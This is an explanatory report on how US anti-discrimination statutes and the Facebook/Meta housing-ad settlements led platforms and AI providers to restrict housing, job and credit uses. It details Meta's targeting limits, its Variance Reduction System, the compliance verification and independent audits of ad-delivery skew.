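# How anti-discrimination law shapes which sectors AI providers restrict

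## What the law covers and how AI companies restrict sectors

Generative AI is software that writes text, makes images or answers questions on request. The companies that sell it allow customers to use it for almost any lawful business, but they put special limits on a few sectors, usually housing, jobs, credit, insurance and medicine. For example, OpenAI sells advertising space inside its chatbot, ChatGPT, but its *Ad policies*, in the version of November 20, 2026, prohibit ads for individual job openings and for individual homes to rent or buy. A job board may advertise itself if neither the ad nor the page it links to mentions a particular vacancy. The rules for mortgages are looser, and US lenders may advertise them if OpenAI approves the lender, case by case.

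OpenAI prohibits ads for jobs and homes, along with ads for alcohol, gambling and dating apps. Its stated reasons are user trust and brand safety, but anti-discrimination law may be another. Housing, employment and credit (the HEC sectors) each have a federal statute against discrimination, and plaintiffs have used those statutes to challenge online advertising. Whether the statutes explain OpenAI's rule depends partly on what they prohibit and whom they bind.

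### The three statutes

| | Fair Housing Act (1968) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Selling, renting and financing homes | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Hiring, firing, pay, job referral, training |
| Protected traits | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, familial status | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of consumer credit rights | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin |
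| Whom it binds | Sellers, landlords and others who deny housing or publish housing ads; for home loans, firms in that business | Creditors, including anyone who regularly arranges credit | Employers, employment agencies, unions, training programs |

The Fair Housing Act has the broadest rule on advertising. The U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* makes it unlawful to "make, print, or publish" an ad for the sale or rental of a dwelling that indicates a preference based on a protected trait. Familial status, which Congress added in 1988, mostly means having children in the household, so "no kids" in a rental ad breaks the rule just as "whites only" does. The rule applies to publishers as well as landlords. In the early 1970s, a federal appeals court rejected a newspaper publisher's argument that Congress had never meant it to cover newspapers.

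Title VII's narrower clause bars employers, employment agencies, unions and joint training committees from publishing job notices that indicate a preference based on a protected trait, according to the U.S. Code's *Other unlawful employment practices* (2023). It makes an exception when religion, sex or national origin is a genuine requirement of the job, but not for race. The clause does not list newspapers or websites that merely carry the notice. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act extends job protection to workers aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act extends it to people with disabilities.

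The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has no advertising clause, but in 1975 the Federal Reserve Board reasoned that a lender could discriminate before anybody applied. It barred statements, in advertising or elsewhere, that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying. That rule is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now runs. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) narrowed the rule to statements of intent to discriminate. It also provides that an encouraging message aimed at one group does not count as discouraging people who never received it. Under this provision, a credit card ad that a lender sends only to men does not count as discouraging women.

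OpenAI bans job and home listings but allows mortgage ads. Congress similarly wrote advertising clauses for housing and jobs but not for credit. The match could easily be a coincidence. Mortgage lending still carries legal risk under both the Fair Housing Act and ECOA, and banning individual listings is also a sensible way to keep out rental scams.

The three statutes don't explain why AI companies restrict some other sectors. None of them governs medical treatment, and they apply to insurance only in a limited way. In 2016, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published a notice on how one part of fair housing law applies to insurers, according to HUD's (2026) proposal to withdraw the underlying rule.

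### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a landlord turns away couples with children or an employer tells a platform to hide a job ad from women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if no one intended to discriminate.

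The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately kept out Black applicants. The Court held the company liable even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel criticizes the doctrine in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) but clearly explains how a case works. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Raw workforce statistics are not enough; the Supreme Court rejected them in a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business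 necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

Under the U.S. Code, a worker may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A language model that scores résumés seems like a natural candidate for such a challenge, since even its developer would struggle to say which line of a résumé affected the score.

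The four-fifths rule is the usual test of whether a gap between groups is large enough to count. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of their guidelines on employee selection, and it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Each group's selection rate is divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, and a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer uses a model to screen 100 men and 100 women, and the model passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women, the ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.60, or 0.67, which is below 0.8. If 48 women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, which is not below the threshold.

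The ratio does not account for sample size. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is the same 0.67, but a screen that ignored sex would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times. A ratio below 0.8 also does not settle a case, because the employer can still justify the practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, addressed AI hiring tools in May 2023. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) treats them as selection procedures under the existing law.

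Title VII forbids employers to close a gap between groups by adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. Discarding the results can also be illegal. New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have faced disparate-impact liability for keeping the results. A company whose model shows a gap can therefore get into legal trouble by leaving it or by correcting it in the wrong way. Staying out of the sector avoids both risks, which gives even a company with good intentions a reason for caution.

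Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in some HEC sectors than in others. For employment, it is in the text of Title VII, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015. The Court has never ruled on it for credit, where it rested on legislative history that the Federal Reserve Board relied on in 1977. The CFPB removed the doctrine for credit in April 2026, as part of a wider federal retreat that also threatens the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines containing that rule had gone to the White House for review.

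### Why a platform or an AI company might be liable

The obvious defendant in a housing case is the landlord, and in a hiring case the employer. Online platforms do more than newspapers did to determine who sees an ad, though they can say that they only carried it. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the ad (ad targeting), and the platform's software then picks which of those people see it (ad delivery). A landlord may ask for every adult in Chicago and still reach a mostly white audience because an algorithm predicted who would click.

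The US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook, in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms decided which users received housing ads and relied in part on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. Under this theory, Meta itself made the discriminatory choice. No judge ruled on the theory in that case because the court approved a settlement six days after the government filed its complaint.

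The main shield for online companies is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A website, unlike a newspaper, can therefore usually carry a landlord's "no children" ad without answering for it, and a federal appeals court reached that result for the classified site Craigslist in 2008. The protection stops where the company helps create the content. Also in 2008, another appeals court denied it to Roommates.com for a questionnaire that made users disclose their sex and whether they had children. (The site won in the end, on the ground that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate.)

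The legal protection for hosts of other people's text is less certain to cover generative AI than ad delivery. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a rental description and gets back a line about a flat "ideal for a couple without children". The AI company's model wrote that line, and the housing statute applies to whoever makes an ad as well as whoever publishes it. The company could argue that the landlord supplied the facts, chose to publish the result, and used the model much as one uses a word processor. That argument is stronger if the landlord asked for the phrase than if the model added it unprompted. In either case, the company cannot count on the protection, because its model generated the text.

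Liability also depends on whether a company provides the AI or deploys it. A provider makes a generative AI model or tool and sets the terms for using it. A deployer uses the model in its own product or decisions, such as a bank that scores loan applications with it or an employer that ranks résumés. The employment and credit statutes are aimed mainly at deployers, and a provider that sells a general-purpose model can argue with some justification that it neither hires nor lends.

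It is not always clear whom these laws cover. ECOA's definition of a creditor includes anyone who "regularly arranges" credit, and the regulatory definition on the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page extends, for some purposes, to people who regularly refer applicants to lenders. A chatbot that steered borrowers to particular banks might come close to meeting that definition. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software.

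Providers manage this exposure partly through their usage policies, the contract rules on what customers may do with a model. A clause that forbids customers from letting a model reject tenants on its own reduces the chance of harm and gives the provider a rule to cite if a tenant sues. A provider may find such a clause worth writing even if it has never lost a case and doesn't think it would.

### Three kinds of sector restriction

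Some restrictions withhold a particular tool from a sector. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads. The tool had let advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. Housing advertisers kept their access to Facebook but lost the tool, regardless of their intentions.

Other restrictions ban a use outright, no matter how the customer behaves, as OpenAI does with ads for individual jobs and homes. OpenAI can enforce this ban fairly easily because it reviews each ad and landing page before the ad runs. A ban on screening tenants through a general-purpose model, for example, is much harder to enforce, because the provider may see little more than text from a customer's software.

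The third kind attaches a condition. OpenAI accepts mortgage ads only from approved US advertisers and may ask for proof of a license. In usage policies, the typical condition is human review, where a person examines an AI output before it affects someone. Conditions keep the sector open, but the provider has to rely on the deployer to follow them. A provider can require a loan officer to review every refusal, but it will rarely know whether the officer read the file.

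### Two questions about the sector lists

The restrictions may come partly from housing, employment and credit (HEC) law and the lawsuits under it, and partly from medical regulation, foreign law, fear of bad publicity, or a company's own view of where its models are unreliable. The best evidence of the cause would be a binding settlement that requires a restriction, or a company's own statement of its reasons. A policy that lists exactly housing, employment and credit probably copies an existing grouping, whereas one that also lists medicine, law and education needs a broader explanation. Timing is weaker evidence, because companies copy each other and a rule can appear after a lawsuit without resulting from it. The federal retreat from disparate impact is a better test. If the restrictions exist because of federal disparate-impact liability, some of them should loosen as it weakens, although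 state law and private lawsuits could keep them in place.

The other question is whether the listed sectors are the ones where AI does most harm. Answering it requires comparable tests outside the list, not just evidence that a model is biased in hiring. These could be paired tests, for example, which change only a trait such as the name on an application and compare the outcomes. Tests for bias will still miss errors that harm people regardless of race, such as a wrong dose of medicine. Records of incidents and complaints capture more kinds of harm, but they are also biased. Federal law gives people who suspect discrimination in housing, jobs or credit an agency to complain to, so complaints will be concentrated in those sectors even if AI does as much damage in others. A restriction that works will also lower the count in its own sector, which will make the restriction look unnecessary.

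## The advertising settlements that turned three statutes into a software category

Since December 2019, anyone advertising to Americans on Facebook has had to declare whether a campaign offers housing, jobs or credit. If it does, Facebook turns off much of the usual ad targeting. In its instructions for developers, Facebook's parent company, Meta, attributes this rule to a legal settlement. A later settlement, with the federal government, changed how Meta's algorithms choose who sees a housing ad.

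### The exclusion lawsuits

In 2016, ProPublica reported that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by race, according to The Verge's *Meta's new ad system addresses allegations that it enabled housing discrimination* (2023). The practice resembled old newspaper notices that asked for male workers or white tenants, but it was harder to catch because the people excluded never saw the ads.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Communications Workers of America were among the groups that sued Facebook. By early 2019, the company faced three lawsuits and several complaints at the EEOC. The claims covered housing, employment and credit, as did the settlement Facebook announced on March 19, 2019.

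*Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in 'Historic' Legal Accord* (Eidelson and Frier, 2019) reports that Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers in the three sectors target by age, gender or ZIP code, and to require them to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law. Staff and software would check the ads, and anyone could search the housing ads, including people outside the advertiser's chosen audience. Facebook would also pay about $5 million in legal fees and compensation, and meet the plaintiff groups every six months for three years.

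Facebook did not concede that demographic targeting was wrong in general, and it did not expect the changes to affect its revenue much. The deal also left advertisers open to lawsuits. A separate suit continued against Amazon, T-Mobile and hundreds of other employers, which the plaintiffs accused of using Facebook's tools to filter out older job-hunters.

Nearly all these terms dealt with what advertisers could choose. Facebook's only promise about its own algorithms was to study their potential for unintended bias.

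### HUD's charge

HUD's fair housing office had filed its own administrative complaint in August 2018, and HUD issued a formal charge of discrimination on March 28, 2019, nine days after Facebook announced the private settlement. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the 2018 complaint covered both Facebook's targeting options and its delivery processes. Even a complete fix for targeting would therefore have resolved only part of HUD's case.

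Outside researchers were making the same point at about that time. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges their concern that ad delivery might favor certain groups even when an advertiser chose an extremely broad audience. Removing targeting options does not address that problem.

Facebook chose in April 2019 to have a federal court decide the charge. Under the Fair Housing Act, that choice gives the government 30 days to sue. The two sides agreed to suspend the deadline and then negotiated for more than three years. During that time, Facebook changed its software to carry out the private settlement.

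### What a Special Ad Category does

The 2019 settlement terms became a required field in the form for creating an ad campaign. The field originally offered housing, employment and credit as separate values, and advertisers selling anything else now have to enter "none". Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers whose software places ads automatically, describes what happens when an advertiser picks one of the three.

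Suppose a landlord wants to show a flat to women aged 25 to 35 in one ZIP code, and declares the campaign as housing:

| What the landlord asks for | What the software allows |
|---|---|
| Women only | All genders |
| Ages 25 to 35 | Ages 18 to 65 and over, with no narrower range |
| One ZIP code | An area with a radius of at least 15 miles around a city, address or map pin |
| Everyone in the city except one district | No location exclusions |
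| People who resemble current tenants | No lookalike audiences |
| People with a chosen interest | Only interests on a list that Meta has approved |

A lookalike audience is a group of people Meta's software selects because they resemble the advertiser's existing audience, such as current customers. If the landlord submits any of the forbidden settings, Meta's system returns what the guide calls a "hard error", which identifies the setting, and the campaign cannot run until the landlord changes it.

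The location rule exists because many American neighborhoods are segregated, so a ZIP code can stand in for race. A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 700 square miles, more than twice the land area of New York City. But the landlord still picks the center, and a circle centered well out in the suburbs will reach a different audience from one centered downtown.

This restriction is much firmer than a clause in a usage policy, because a landlord who declares a housing ad cannot ignore it. But it depends on that declaration, and a landlord who enters "none" gets all the targeting options unless Meta notices. Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to catch undeclared ads and may pause them. From 2023, the federal settlement required Meta to report how often that detection made errors on housing ads.

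The three statutes differ, but Facebook in effect took the strictest treatment of each trait and applied it to housing, credit and job ads. A housing advertiser cannot select an age range, although the Fair Housing Act does not list age among its protected traits. Credit ads face the same limits as job ads, although ECOA has no advertising clause. This uniform treatment gave the company one set of rules to build and enforce, and probably spared it arguments over which law covered a given ad.

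### How the category spread

Meta required the declaration for US advertisers and US audiences from December 4, 2019, for ads reaching Canada from December 3, 2020, and for ads reaching Europe from December 7, 2021. In January 2025 (the developer guide gives both January 14 and January 21), it replaced the credit category with a wider one called financial products and services for advertisers in the United States or reaching people there. Financial products normally include savings accounts and investments, which ECOA does not cover because they are not credit.

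According to its developer guide, Meta created the categories to support a commitment in "a historic settlement agreement". The federal settlement records that Meta had limited targeting for housing ads since December 2019 under its deal with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Both the company's statement and the court document therefore indicate that anti-discrimination litigation produced the original list of three sectors.

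US housing law and the 2019 claims do not explain the later growth, since the law does not oblige Meta to restrict a landlord in Lyon advertising to people in Lyon, and the claims did not concern savings accounts. Meta describes the foreign extensions as part of a global approach to preventing discrimination, and the financial category as part of its efforts to promote fairness. It may also have considered local law. In Europe, for instance, it lets credit advertisers choose an age range to meet industry and local requirements. Once the field existed, adding a country or a product to it took little work, which may explain as much of the spread as any statute does.

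The same field also has a value for ads about social issues, elections and politics. Political advertisers must obtain authorization from Meta, but the category does not limit their choice of audience. A sector can therefore be on the same list as housing for reasons unrelated to discrimination law. The field was already available in 2023, when Meta barred housing, employment and credit advertisers, among others, from its generative ad tools.

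### The 2022 settlement and its two remedies

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and filed the settlement the same day. Like HUD's case, its complaint challenged both the targeting options that Meta gave housing advertisers and Meta's own delivery algorithms. The settlement's remedies for the two have little in common.

The settlement barred Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly described people by a trait the Fair Housing Act protects, or whose name appeared to be associated with one. Meta was already following this rule under the 2019 deal, but it now also had to show the government any new option before adding it to the housing menu. The government had 30 days to object, and if the two sides could not agree, Meta needed the court's approval.

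To address ad delivery, Meta had to build a system, the VRS, that would make the people who saw a housing ad more closely match the people eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. The government could then check the results numerically. Banning targeting options could not fix delivery, because Meta itself made the disputed choice of who saw an ad.

Lookalike audiences fall between the two, because the advertiser chooses to use the tool but an algorithm picks the people. In 2019 Facebook had tried to make the tool safe by removing age, gender and ZIP code from its inputs, and had renamed it Special Ad Audience. The government argued that the revised tool still discriminated by race and sex in picking who was eligible for an ad. That is plausible, because the pages people like and the sites they visit reveal much of the same information as the removed inputs. Meta dropped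 the tool for housing ads by the end of 2022, as the settlement required. It also withdrew the tool from employment and credit ads, explaining that advertisers might have used it to get around the other protections.

Meta has also removed features from the models that deliver HEC ads in the United States and Canada if they use traits people report in their profiles or have names that suggest a protected trait. Its long list of protected traits draws on major federal and state laws. Besides race and sex, it includes breastfeeding, smoking, firearm ownership and years of driving experience. A few entries, such as an insurer's refusal to renew a policy, appear to come from insurance law. Meta doubts that removing inputs is enough. It argued in a 2023 paper that where past injustice has shaped people's behavior, as in American housing, a model that accurately predicts that behavior can reproduce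 the injustice.

The complaint alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact, a distinction separate from the one between targeting and delivery. According to the Justice Department (2022), Meta was liable for disparate treatment because it intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them, and for disparate impact because the algorithms affected users differently by group. The VRS addresses only outcomes. Noting this mismatch, lawyers writing in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor asked whether the government now thought disparate-impact principles applied to advertising generally or had just found a convenient way to reverse disparate treatment. They said they could not tell. The answer affects how much the case shows about disparate-impact liability, because a company's reliance on protected traits can be unlawful without any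 disparate-impact doctrine.

The settlement, in which Meta denied any wrongdoing, does not resolve the question either. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time but a trivial amount for a company of its size. Building the VRS and accepting four years of supervision cost it far more.

The agreement covered only housing, because the government sued only under the Fair Housing Act. But it defined housing ads broadly enough to include mortgages, home appraisals and homeowner's insurance, so it also covered some credit and insurance ads. Meta chose to go further. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Roy Austin, Meta's vice president for civil rights, wrote that HUD had raised concerns about housing ads specifically but that Meta planned to use the method for employment and credit ads too. By then, the three-sector grouping of 2019 had become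 Meta's usual approach.

### How the VRS works

Meta sells each opportunity to show an ad by auction. It multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking, and adds a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins. If women are more likely than men to click on an apartment ad, the ad therefore wins more of the auctions to reach women.

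The VRS first estimates the make-up of the ad's eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's settings and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. It bases the estimate on a sample of these people, counting each person in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time.

The ad then runs without interference for a set number of impressions (single showings of an ad to one person). After that, the system counts the impressions by sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and by race or ethnicity, which it estimates because Meta does not keep that information.

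The estimate uses a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live. Suppose 30% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a certain ZIP code. Multiplying 30 by four gives 120, against 70 for white, so living in that ZIP code raises the estimated chance that someone with that surname is Black from 30% to 120 out of 190, or 63%. Meta adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work backward from them to an individual.

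The system then compares the impressions so far with the eligible audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the formula for the gap, which the settlement calls variance. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's eligible and actual shares. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 70% of the actual one, the shares for women and men each differ by 20 points, and half of the 40-point total gives a variance of 20%. This means that 20 of every 100 impressions would have to move from women to men for the two audiences to match.

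If there is a gap, the VRS changes the ad's chances in later auctions by adjusting the pacing multiplier, an existing control that Meta uses to stop a campaign from spending its budget too fast. For example, an ad with a total value of 10 loses to a rival at 12, but a 30% boost raises its value to 13 and it wins. For other users, the VRS applies no boost, so the ad is more likely to lose. The VRS measures the gap again after each batch of impressions and revises its strategy until the campaign ends.

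If the first 1,000 impressions of the landlord's ad went 70% to women, an even split of the next 1,000 would bring women's overall share to 60% and the variance down to 10%. Getting the variance to 5% would require 60% of the second batch to go to men. A small campaign may end before the system has had time to correct the skew, and Meta lists low-volume ads among its technical difficulties.

The VRS does not receive the sex or race of any individual user. It receives group totals and a numerical summary of each user's past behavior, and it was trained in simulations to identify which boosts, for which kinds of summary, tend to shrink the gap. Meta (2023) presents this as a privacy measure. It may also have a legal advantage, since boosting an ad for a user because she is Black would come close to the disparate treatment the government had alleged. But the method works only to the extent that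 behavior reveals group membership, and Meta concedes that the summaries are likely to have some correlation with it.

The VRS also depends on the targeting rules. If a landlord could choose an all-male audience, the eligible and actual audiences would both be 100% male, so the variance would be zero and the VRS would have nothing to correct. Meta makes a milder version of this point, arguing that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline given the limits on targeting. Neither the targeting rules nor the VRS applies to a housing ad that the landlord has not declared and Meta has not caught.

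### The thresholds and what Guidehouse verified

In June 2022 the parties had not yet settled how well the VRS had to perform. Their agreement gave them until the end of the year to set targets. If they failed, it would lapse and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. They agreed in principle at the end of December, and the Justice Department set out the numerical targets in a letter to the judge dated January 9, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023).

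Each target is a share of housing ads that must fall at or below a given variance. The targets rose in steps during 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed, the government accepted and Meta paid, checked the results every four months. The figures for ads with at least 300 impressions, including results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), are as follows:

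| Variance | Target, April 30, 2023 | Target, December 31, 2023 | Result, January–April 2024 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 69.7% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 48.5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods. It also met slightly stricter targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The margins on race were thin in early 2024, at 1.3 percentage points for the 10% threshold, and had widened by the summer.

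The targets are less demanding than they look. Even the final ones allow about one housing ad in five to miss the 10% mark on race, and a variance of 10% can hide a large shortfall for a small group. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Hispanic, and the actual audience is 70% white, 10% Black and 20% Hispanic. The variance is exactly 10%, so the ad passes, although Black users received only half their share of the impressions. The same ad would fail the four-fifths rule, which compares rates between groups and requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The Black rate is 0.5 and the white rate is about 1.17, a ratio of 0.43. With an audience split evenly between men and women, a 10% variance means 60 impressions for one sex to 40 for the other, a ratio of 0.67, which also fails. A 5% variance gives a ratio of 0.82, which just passes. The four-fifths rule is a useful comparison,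 but it applies to hiring, not to housing ads, so Meta had no duty to meet it.

Mitra Ebadolahi of Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, objected in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) that variance measures impressions and not people. If an ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, the impressions split evenly and the variance is zero. Meta's description of the system, which sometimes withholds a boost so that an ad loses the auction, suggests that Meta can also shrink a gap by showing an ad less to the group that was seeing more of it, without showing it more to anyone else. Ebadolahi also objected that every ad counts equally toward the target, whether it had a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could comply by applying the system only to small ads. The terms would allow that, but the Justice Department (2023) announced that the VRS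 would operate on all housing ads, and nothing in Guidehouse's summaries indicates otherwise. Outside researchers who tested the system on real ads found that it did reduce variance, though at a higher cost to advertisers for each person reached.

Guidehouse's verification was limited. The firm recalculated the variance of each ad and got the same coverage figures as Meta, to the decimal, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied because user-level data was not available. It tested the rest of the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% probability that Meta uses as its cut-off for estimating race. It accepted the cut-off because regulators and academics commonly use it.

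The reports also describe some software problems. A faulty component drew samples of the eligible audience that were too small until Meta replaced it in mid-January 2024. Meta's calculation left out some ads that advertisers had declared in more than one category, such as housing and credit together, though the VRS had still processed them. It also left out some impressions because Meta did not know the user's sex or ZIP code, or because the audience was too small for the privacy method. Guidehouse estimated the largest combined effect these problems could have had and found it smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed. That supports the conclusion that Meta did what it had agreed to do. Guidehouse was not asked to determine whether more Black or female users found homes as a result.

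### Whether the VRS still runs

Meta started the VRS for US housing ads in January 2023 and added US employment and credit ads that October. Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that housing and employment ads in Canada would follow within days. The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after the judge approved the settlement. Meta's duty to run the VRS under the agreement and the 30-day review of new targeting options ended with it. Meta also lost the government's promise not to bring related housing suits, which lasted only for the term, but the government's release of its earlier claims is permanent.

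The public record does not show whether the VRS is still running. In June 2025, Ebadolahi described it as in use for any ad that the advertiser declares as housing, employment or credit. Meta's developer guide, updated in May 2026, still lists the targeting limits but does not mention the VRS, though a guide to setting up campaigns would not necessarily mention it. Austin's page has not been updated since December 2023. Neither the guide nor Austin's page contains a commitment to keep the system after the settlement or an announcement that Meta has switched it off.

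Federal records end even earlier. The settlement called for a report every four months, which makes ten reporting periods by the end of April 2026. The Justice Department's page for the case lists five reports, the latest covering the summer of 2024. The page dates from January 2025, so later reports may exist that the department never posted. The agreement also let the two sides ask the court to end it early, but the page does not mention any such request.

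## Audits of who is shown housing, job and credit ads

Guidehouse could only check the VRS against totals that Meta supplied. Outside researchers can collect their own evidence by buying ads. They give each ad the same targeting and budget, change one thing, such as the job on offer, and compare the audiences. Researchers have used this method to measure delivery skew, test the VRS, and look for skew in sectors that the settlements didn't cover.

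### Separating the platform's choice from other causes

An uneven audience for an ad doesn't prove that the platform favored anyone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a 2015 study in which Datta and colleagues simulated male and female web users and found that Google showed the men more ads for a career-coaching service that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or the users had caused the difference.

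*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes the main possible reasons an ad reaches some groups more than others. The platform predicts which users will find an ad relevant, and its predictions may follow stereotypes. Groups also differ in how often they click on a given kind of ad. Other advertisers may bid heavily for some users, making them more expensive to reach. In 2019, Lambrecht and Tucker found that a gender-neutral ad for science and technology careers reached more men than women because women cost more to reach, which can happen even if the platform makes no assumption about who likes science.

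To separate the platform's effect from outside causes, researchers run ads in pairs, at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget. If fewer white people are online that day, or a rival advertiser is bidding heavily for them, both ads lose white viewers. Suppose half the target audience is Black. If Black users make up 60% of the people who see each ad, the cause is probably outside the platform. If they make up 60% for one ad and 50% for the other, the platform has treated the two ads differently.

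Meta reports the locations of an ad's viewers but not their race, so researchers use location as a proxy for race. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) gives an example using North Carolina's public voter file, which records each voter's race. The researcher uploads a list of Black voters from the Raleigh area and white voters from the Charlotte area, and Meta matches the names to accounts. Each person the ad reaches in Raleigh is then counted as Black and each person in Charlotte as white, and views anywhere else are ignored. The researcher then repeats the test with the cities swapped, so that a difference between the cities isn't mistaken for a difference between races.

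This method covers only registered voters whom Meta can match to accounts, and the match rate can differ by race. In one later test, a list with equal numbers of Black and white voters produced an eligible audience that was only about 42% Black. Paired ads largely avoid this problem because auditors compare the two ads with each other rather than comparing one ad with an ideal 50%.

### Job and credit ads before the VRS

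In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski, Bogen and colleagues used paired ads on Facebook and found skew in who saw them that the advertiser had not asked for. The paper appeared in April 2019, weeks after Facebook settled with civil rights groups.

Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that with identical targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. The ad's content and the advertiser's budget each contributed to the skew. Budget can matter because an advertiser with little money may never reach users who are more expensive to advertise to.

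Lumber workers and cashiers need different experience, so if more men than women have worked in lumber, a mostly male audience for lumber ads might reflect qualifications, which an employer may legitimately care about. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for this by pairing ads for jobs that required the same qualifications at employers whose workforces differed by sex. If two companies are hiring delivery drivers, one with mostly male drivers and the other with mostly female drivers, and the first company's ad goes to more men than the second's, the drivers' qualifications cannot explain the difference.

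The researchers ran the same ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and found a statistically significant skew by sex in Facebook's delivery but not in LinkedIn's. That suggests the skew was avoidable, although people use the two platforms for different reasons, and LinkedIn, as a careers platform, probably has more information about who wants which job.

There is less evidence on credit ads than on housing and job ads. Brody reports a Carnegie Mellon study in which 58% of credit ads with neutral targeting went to a greater percentage of men than of women, even though women used Facebook more and received more ads on average.

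Sapiezynski and colleagues audited Special Ad Audience, the targeting tool Facebook introduced to replace lookalike audiences, and found that demographic bias persisted. Their result supports the government's later complaint about the tool. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) could not have corrected this bias, because it adjusts ad delivery to match the eligible audience.

The 2019 and 2021 audits established that ad delivery can skew an audience even when the advertiser has chosen neutral targeting. Meta has since changed how it delivers housing, employment and credit ads in the United States, so the audits' percentages can't be used to estimate who sees an American job ad now.

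### Testing the VRS from outside

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested each ad twice, once with Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) and once without. Advertisers must declare housing ads, and declaring an ad as housing switches the VRS on, so the researchers could not run real housing ads without it. Instead, they took ads for other things and declared one copy of each as housing.

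The audit used six ads: a hair product, golf, two public universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, targeting a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. Three repetitions, with separate tests for race and sex, produced 36 comparisons.

The VRS reduced variance by race from above 10%, the main threshold in the settlement, to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was lower even without the VRS, at below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons.

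The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience for these figures, because only Meta can calculate it. They averaged the audiences of the ads that ran with the VRS, so those ads will tend to look close to the estimate. The raw audience shares do not depend on that estimate, and they also changed a lot. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair-product ad without the VRS and 43–44% with it.

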